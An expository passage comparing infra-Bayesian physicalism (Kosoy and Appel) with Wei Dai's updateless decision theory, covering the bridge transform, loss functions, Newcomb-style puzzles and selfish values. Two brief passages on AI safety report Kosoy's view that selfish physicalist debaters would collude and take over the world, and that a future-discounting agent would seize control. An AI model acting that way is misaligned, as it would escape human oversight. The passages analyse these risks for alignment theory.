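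Corollary 4.5 extends the agreement to agents with a general computer. It adds programs unrelated to the agent and requires that the agent's beliefs about them not depend on its policy. Kosoy and Appel call this the assumption of no entanglement. They need it because an agent that uses its computer to simulate itself should expect to experience the simulations. The bridge transform may leave open whether none, some or all of the other programs are running, but this doesn't affect the result because a selfish loss depends only on runs of the agent's own code.

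These theorems test the bridge transform and the selfish loss, but they give little support to the fair rule in particular. In a causal law, nothing depends on what the code would return on a history that doesn't occur, so the naive rule gives the same numbers as the fair rule. The two rules give different numbers only in problems that the corollaries exclude.

### How far to go without updating

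Kosoy discussed such problems in an online exchange about infra-Bayesian agents. She said that an agent that sees something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others, or it can't learn. An updateless agent must instead follow the best policy for a situation that its own assumptions rule out. She thought that avoiding updates is right up to a point, but that she would give up reflective consistency in cases like these to keep the ability to learn. Her correspondent still expected a learning agent to solve such problems. Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible, but she didn't have a proof.

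She first included physicalist agents in this argument, then corrected herself. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, seeing a full box adds one observation to a history the agent has really lived through, so the fair rule covers it even if the box turns out to be empty. A physicalist whose policy is to take one box on seeing the million therefore gets credit for the full box, and takes only that box.

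The physicalist does worse if the predictor considers histories further from the actual one. In Kosoy's first example, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. An updateless agent takes one box in both cases and gets $1,000,000. Suppose a physicalist presses A. The history in which it pressed B includes an act it didn't choose, so its policy doesn't cover that run, and in the worst case the agent in that run takes both boxes. The opaque box is then empty whatever the physicalist does after pressing A, so the physicalist takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

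Kosoy said only that a physicalist might do this, and the result depends on the hypothesis. If Θ allows only computational universes in which the code gives the same answer after either button, taking one box implies that the other run also takes one, and the agent gets the million. This example has no impossible observation, because the agent could have pressed B. When it loses $999,000, it does so because it treats the version of itself that pressed B as a different agent.

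Her second example does involve an impossible observation. The agent sees a green or a red light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb's problem. The light is always red, but Omega fills the box if the agent would take one box after green and A, or after green and B. An updateless agent plans to take one box after green and both after red, and it collects $1,001,000. The physicalist agent's policy would cover the green light alone, since that is a single false observation. But Omega runs the agent's code on "green, then A" without first running it on "green" to find out which button it would press. This leaves a gap in the history, so the policy doesn't cover it. In the worst case the box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000.

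If Omega ran the code one step earlier as well, the physicalist would have a reason to take one box after green. As in the punishing version of counterfactual mugging, one more step of simulation changes the choice, even though the agent sees nothing different. Kosoy and Appel can defend this because they count an additional step as an additional experience. An updateless agent doesn't need to know how Omega made its prediction.

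Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning for physicalists that separates a period of running computations from a period of acting. She concedes that it also departs from the updateless ideal, but defends this on the principle that in a fair problem, agents are judged by their decisions and not by how they reach them. In a repeated counterfactual mugging over unknown digits of pi, she expects such an agent to pay if Omega uses a new digit each time and to refuse if Omega reuses the same digit indefinitely.

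## Rewriting one theory's preferences in the other's terms

Which computations the universe runs affects Kosoy and Appel's calculation in two ways. The loss depends on the manifest facts α, and a policy covers only histories whose earlier steps the universe has computed. Without these two features, the calculation would not depend on the physical universe and would look much like Dai's algorithm.

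### From a physicalist's loss to Dai's sum

Suppose the loss is never negative and depends only on y, the outputs of the programs, so we can write it as L(y). Suppose also that the agent uses the naive rule, under which a policy π fixes what the agent's code returns on every history. Let Y_π be the set of computational universes in which the code's outputs match π. The agent has hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂, … with prior probabilities ζ₁, ζ₂, ….

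Kosoy and Appel define the loss of π as the largest value of Σ θ(y, α) L(y) among the contributions θ in the agent's total belief that have no weight outside Y_π. The derivation below is not from Dai or from Kosoy and Appel, but it only combines their definitions.

1. Let L_π(y) equal L(y) if y is in Y_π, and 0 otherwise. If we delete a contribution's weight outside Y_π, the result is smaller, so it still belongs to the belief. The loss of π is therefore the largest expected value of L_π over the whole belief, with no condition on θ.
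2. The total belief is the average of the beliefs from the separate hypotheses, weighted by the prior. We can pick the worst contribution for each hypothesis separately, so the worst case of the average is the average of the worst cases.
3. For hypothesis i, we need the worst expected value of L_π under Br(Θ_i). L_π ignores α, and by Proposition 2.1, Br(Θ_i) turns back into Θ_i when we ignore α. We can therefore use Θ_i itself.
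4. L_π also ignores the physical state, so we can add up each contribution in Θ_i over all the physical states. This leaves a set of measures on Γ, which we can call Θ_i^Γ.

The result is

loss(π) = Σ_i ζ_i × max Σ_y μ(y) L(y),

where, for each i, the maximum runs over the measures μ in Θ_i^Γ that have no weight outside Y_π. In words, the agent takes each hypothesis, finds the worst expected loss among the measures under which it follows π, and averages the results using its prior.

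A reader asked Kosoy why the agent needs anything more than a prior over Γ, since the physical states drop out before the loss is evaluated. She answered that the loss and the counterfactuals depend on α. Here neither depends on α, so a prior over beliefs about Γ is enough.

To reach Dai's formula, suppose that for each hypothesis and policy, the remaining measures are a single probability distribution P_{i,π} and the contributions below it. Because losses are never negative, the distribution itself is the worst case. If we write U for −L and M(π, y) for Σ_i ζ_i P_{i,π}(y), minimising the loss is the same as maximising

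EU(π) = Σ_y M(π, y) U(y).

This is the version of Dai's sum that compares whole policies, with M as the mathematical intuition. The list of outputs y replaces his collection of execution histories. Nothing is lost as long as R contains, for every step of every world program, a program that returns the result of that step. (R is finite, so this works only for a finite list of programs with finite runs.)

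Counterfactual mugging shows both forms. Let R contain the agent's answer on "heads" and two runs of Dai's world program, one for each side of the coin, each returning the final balance. The loss is 10,100 minus the average of the two balances. The agent assigns a prior of 0.9 to a hypothesis in which Omega always predicts correctly and 0.1 to a hypothesis that leaves the prediction completely uncertain.

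| Policy | Omega is always right | Prediction uncertain | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5,050 | 10,050 | 5,550 |
| Refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The agent pays. It would still pay if the physical universe were an empty box under both hypotheses, because it cares about the two runs of the program whether or not anything carries them out.

Under the fair rule, α reappears, even with the same loss. Suppose the agent makes one move before it sees the coin, and the universe is an empty box that hasn't computed that move. The policy then doesn't cover the agent's answer on "heads". Whatever the policy, the worst case under the first hypothesis is that the code refuses, which loses 10,000. The worst case under the second is that the code pays after Omega has predicted a refusal, which loses 10,050. Both policies therefore lose 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 10,050 = 10,005, and the agent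 has no reason to pay.

The column for the uncertain prediction doesn't fit Dai's formula. We could make it fit by letting M put all its weight on the worst outcome, but then M would depend on what the agent wants. An agent that pays would be sure Omega predicted a refusal, while an agent that wanted Omega to keep its money would have to be sure Omega predicted payment. Dai's mathematical intuition is supposed to estimate how programs run, which shouldn't depend on the agent's preferences. M must also sum to one for every policy. A hypothesis that is certain the agent will refuse leaves no mass for paying, so the translation works only if each hypothesis leaves the agent's policy open.

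### From Dai's list to what the universe runs

To go the other way, we can put candidate universes on Dai's list as programs P1, P2 and so on, and let U depend on whether each of them runs some program r. The donor, for instance, would give a high value to any run that contains the boy's healthy life. She then needs a way to test whether r runs inside P1.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent looks through P for the places where it calls S. In a short program written for a puzzle, each call is written out as a line of code. A program for the physical universe would update fields or particles and have no line that calls S, let alone one that represents the boy's life.

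The agent doesn't need such a line for its own decisions, only a mathematical intuition on which P's history would be different if S returned something else. This is much the same test as the bridge transform's, applied to one program. But Dai's P_Y only covers suppositions about S. If U refers to r, we also need to specify how P's history would change if r returned something else.

Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 4.1 concerns hypotheses with total uncertainty about y, in which the outputs can allow or forbid a physical history but can't otherwise change its probability. In an ordinary environment, for example, the chance of a day with rain, an umbrella and dry clothes is a fixed number if the agent takes the umbrella and zero if it doesn't. For such hypotheses, the largest possible α is the set of all computational universes that allow the history. A monotone loss is highest at the largest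 α, so the designer can determine α from the history and set U to −L(y, α). The designer must also add the programs in R to the list, so that U can depend on their outputs.

The noisy lamp, which is lit with probability 0.7 on one output and 0.2 on the other, doesn't fit this condition. But Dai's list would not contain the lamp in that form, because each of his programs fully specifies a world. It would list separately the machine that tosses a coin and runs r only on tails, and the machine that always runs r and records its output on a hidden dial. If the agent gives each a weight of 0.5, the probability that r doesn't run is 0.25. Kosoy and Appel's agent, which knows only the lamp's odds, allows this probability to be anything from 0 to 0.5 and plans for the worst case.

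Completeness makes the test for r harder in another way. P1 has only one history, and if its code never mentions r, the code doesn't determine what that history would have been if r had returned another value. That is a logical counterfactual, and the agent would need one for every program U refers to. Kosoy and Appel include the connection between r and physics in the hypothesis and expect the agent to learn it. The bridge transform therefore supplies part of the "faithful translation" that Dai left open, provided the agent has the right hypotheses. It doesn't identify which program is the boy's life, which the translation also requires.

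### Preferences that only Dai's agent can have

With such a test, Dai's agent can want whatever a physicalist wants. A physicalist can't always want what Dai's agent wants, but the monotonicity principle rules out less than it seems to, because it restricts only how the loss varies with α, not how it varies with y. A physicalist could therefore include a world program P in R, along with a program that inspects P's history and counts the acts of cruelty in it, and try to keep the count low. But it would care about P whether or not the universe is anything like P. The preferences it can't have are about whichever universe it lives in.

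One preference the two theories treat differently is wanting a computation not to run. Suppose a historian could settle a question worth 1 to her by simulating a village during a plague, and she values the villagers' suffering at −10, however many times it happens. If she were Dai's agent and gave a probability of 0.01 to the same simulation already running somewhere in the universe, her expected loss from the suffering would be 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so she would refuse. As a 2021 physicalist, she plans for the worst case, in which the simulation is already running. She then loses nothing by running it again, so she goes ahead.

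A critic of infra-Bayesianism argued that the same thing happens to any agent that assumes the worst about places it can't see and cares little about repetitions. Such an agent expects the insides of quarks to be full of torture but empty of ice cream, so it will accept another torture in exchange for giving a child an ice cream. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere, which physicalism assumes for its mathematical properties. Ogren's version drops this assumption, so the historian can refuse.

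The monotonicity restriction also means that two agents can have exactly opposite losses, L and −L, only if, for given outputs, neither cares what the universe runs. Kosoy used this to criticise debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue against each other before a judge. She expected two selfish physicalists to cooperate, take over the world, and run each debater's code on the input "I won the debate". In Ogren's version the loss can be any function of y and α, so two agents can have exactly opposite losses.

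Other preferences remain out of reach in both versions, because they depend on something that y and α don't record:

- Someone may want a prayer recited a thousand times by identical machines. After the first recitation, α stays the same. Dai's U can count the recitations in the history.
- Someone may want a forest to exist and not care for a perfect simulation of it. If the two settle the same outputs, they produce the same α. Dai's U can check whether the trees are in the universe's own cells or in the memory of a computer inside it.
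- Someone may want relief from pain today more than relief in a thousand years. An execution history has an order, so U can give later steps less weight. A program that runs late in physical time counts for a physicalist exactly as much as one that runs early.

The third case matters in practice because people have suggested that an AI system that heavily discounts the future would have little reason to make dangerous long-term plans. Kosoy pointed out that the closest a selfish physicalist can come to such discounting is to care mainly about runs of its own code on short inputs. Such an agent would have a strong reason to take over the world first and then run its code on whatever short inputs it liked.

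Because Dai's agent has this freedom, its designer would have to write rules for counting recitations and for telling a universe's own cells from a computer's memory, and do so for every program on the list.

### Weights, priors and the worst case

Dai's weights on programs and Kosoy and Appel's prior over hypotheses both multiply utilities or losses. Dai leans towards reading his weights as degrees of caring. A designer can raise a weight and lower the utilities it multiplies by the same factor without changing any choice.

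A physicalist has less room to do this. Its loss function gives each pair (y, α) the same number under every hypothesis. If two hypotheses both allow the boy to live a healthy life, the agent can't count that life for less under one of them to make up for that hypothesis having a higher prior. It could make that adjustment only if the pairs showed which hypothesis was true. The prior is therefore much closer to an ordinary belief about which description of the universe is correct, and an observer could in principle work it out from the agent's choices.

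Dai's agent may not have a belief of that kind. He described three boxes, one with an apple, one with an orange, and an opaque one that costs a penny and contains an apple or an orange depending on a coin toss. An agent that maximises expected utility over fruit never pays the penny, because an even mixture of two prizes can't be worth more than the better one. Dai's agent might pay it if it wants an apple in one world program and an orange in another. It then treats both programs as places where things happen, and the question of which one it believes to be real has no clear answer.

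The translation from y keeps this preference, because L(y) can depend jointly on the outputs of both world programs. A physicalist whose loss depends on which computations the universe runs can have a similar preference only if one universe contains both results of the toss, as on a many-worlds view. If the coin lands only one way, the agent averages the two losses and never pays.

A hypothesis can also gain or lose influence without a change to the prior. Suppose a physicalist agent has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the universe certainly runs the agent, and under the second, it does so with probability 0.1. Act A lowers the loss by 1 if the first hypothesis is true, and act B lowers it by 5 if the second is true and the universe runs the agent. The expected reduction in loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.25 for B, so the agent chooses A. Kosoy and Appel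 regard this as an advantage, since a theory that explains the agent's existence ought to count for more. Dai's agent likewise ignores programs that don't depend on S.

Kosoy and Appel note that hypotheses with very many copies of the agent typically have little influence on its decisions, because nearly everything happens whatever the agent does. In Dai's theory, by contrast, a program with a million copies can have an enormous influence if the utility function U adds up what happens to each copy.

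Neither theory explains where its initial weights come from. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai argues that weights chosen before any observation should express total ignorance, yet any definite choice contains information. Favouring short programs, for example, requires choosing a programming language, and the language can be inferred from the resulting weights. Evolution may have built a good prior into our genes, but then we can ask what prior evolution began with. The same objection applies to the simplicity prior that Kosoy and Appel want for physicalist hypotheses. Kosoy has considered removing physical states from the theory and putting the prior directly on beliefs about (y, α), restricted to beliefs that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. This would remove a step but would still require choosing a language for describing those beliefs.

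### Caring about oneself

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he no longer felt sure updateless decision theory was on the right track. One problem he listed was that it leaves out indexical values, which are preferences that refer to one's own position, such as wanting the person now thinking this to be warm. U takes a collection of execution histories and returns a number. No input marks which run is the agent's own, so no choice of U can express such preferences. Dai has added that the agent needn't value all its copies equally. U can favour one copy over another, as long as the ranking is fixed from the start and doesn't depend on which copy the agent finds itself to be.

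Indexical values are excluded because they are not reflectively consistent. Suppose a machine is about to copy a woman who cares only about her own pleasure, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, she wants the chooser to give the other copy 2, since she may wake up as either. Once she is the chooser, she takes the 1. She would therefore give something up beforehand to become a different kind of agent.

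The example comes from the discussion of an earlier post by Dai, *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The agent's utility could depend only on its own perceptions, as AIXI's does. The agent could start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Or it could have a fixed utility function over the world, with a detailed description of the agent built into that function. Only the third agent pays in counterfactual mugging. Dai thought that humans can't start out as the third kind, because nobody is born with such a description in the brain.

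A selfish physicalist is close to Dai's third design. Its loss takes the agent's source code as an extra input and gives low values to good lives of that code. The designer doesn't have to describe the agent, because a program can obtain its own text by quining. Two different programs with the same recipe will each want good lives for themselves. In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter compared this self-reference to a position in a file, which picks out different data when moved to another computer. On that view, humans wouldn't need a description of themselves at birth either, since pointing at whoever is doing the caring would be enough.

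But the code picks out a program, not a position. If the woman were a selfish physicalist, the two copies would be two histories of the same code, one in which she is the chooser and one in which she isn't. Giving away the 2 units leaves the best-off copy with more than keeping the 1 would, and the total is also higher. She therefore gives them away, as she would have planned before the copying, and the chooser gets nothing. Her designer could make the loss count only lives in which she is the chooser. She would then keep the 1, but if she woke up as the other copy, she would still act for the chooser's benefit.

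Neither theory offers a comfortable option to a human who cares about her own position. Dai considers three responses without choosing between them. She could freeze her selfish values as they are now, which would turn her into an agent of his third kind. She could treat each past narrowing of her concern as a mistake and undo it, but if she goes all the way back to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Or she could keep her inconsistent decision rule because she values having one that isn't too alien. Kosoy and Appel suggest a theory that predicts which copy an agent will find itself to be, which would bring position back in, but they haven't worked it out.

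Dai's 2023 list also includes the claim that different methods of reasoning about one's own existence are really different preferences, and he asks where those preferences would come from. For example, suppose one copy of an agent wakes up if a fair coin lands heads, and two copies wake up if it lands tails. Each copy sees a random number on the wall, and the two numbers always differ. Each can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If the agent adds up its copies' winnings, buying at price p is worth 0.5 × (−p) + 0.5 × 2(1 − p) = 1 − 1.5p, so it buys at any price below 2/3. If it averages over its copies, buying is worth 0.5 − p, so it buys only below 1/2. The agent that adds acts as though tails had a probability of 2/3, although the two agents differ only in their preferences.

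In the 2021 theory, a physicalist can add its copies' utilities but can't average them, because an extra unhappy copy would lower the average, which the theory doesn't allow. Ogren's version allows either. If we remove the numbers from the wall, the two copies on tails become identical. For a physicalist, the universe then runs only one computation on tails, so even an agent that adds pays at most 1/2. Dai's agent can have a U that counts both runs, and then it still pays up to 2/3.
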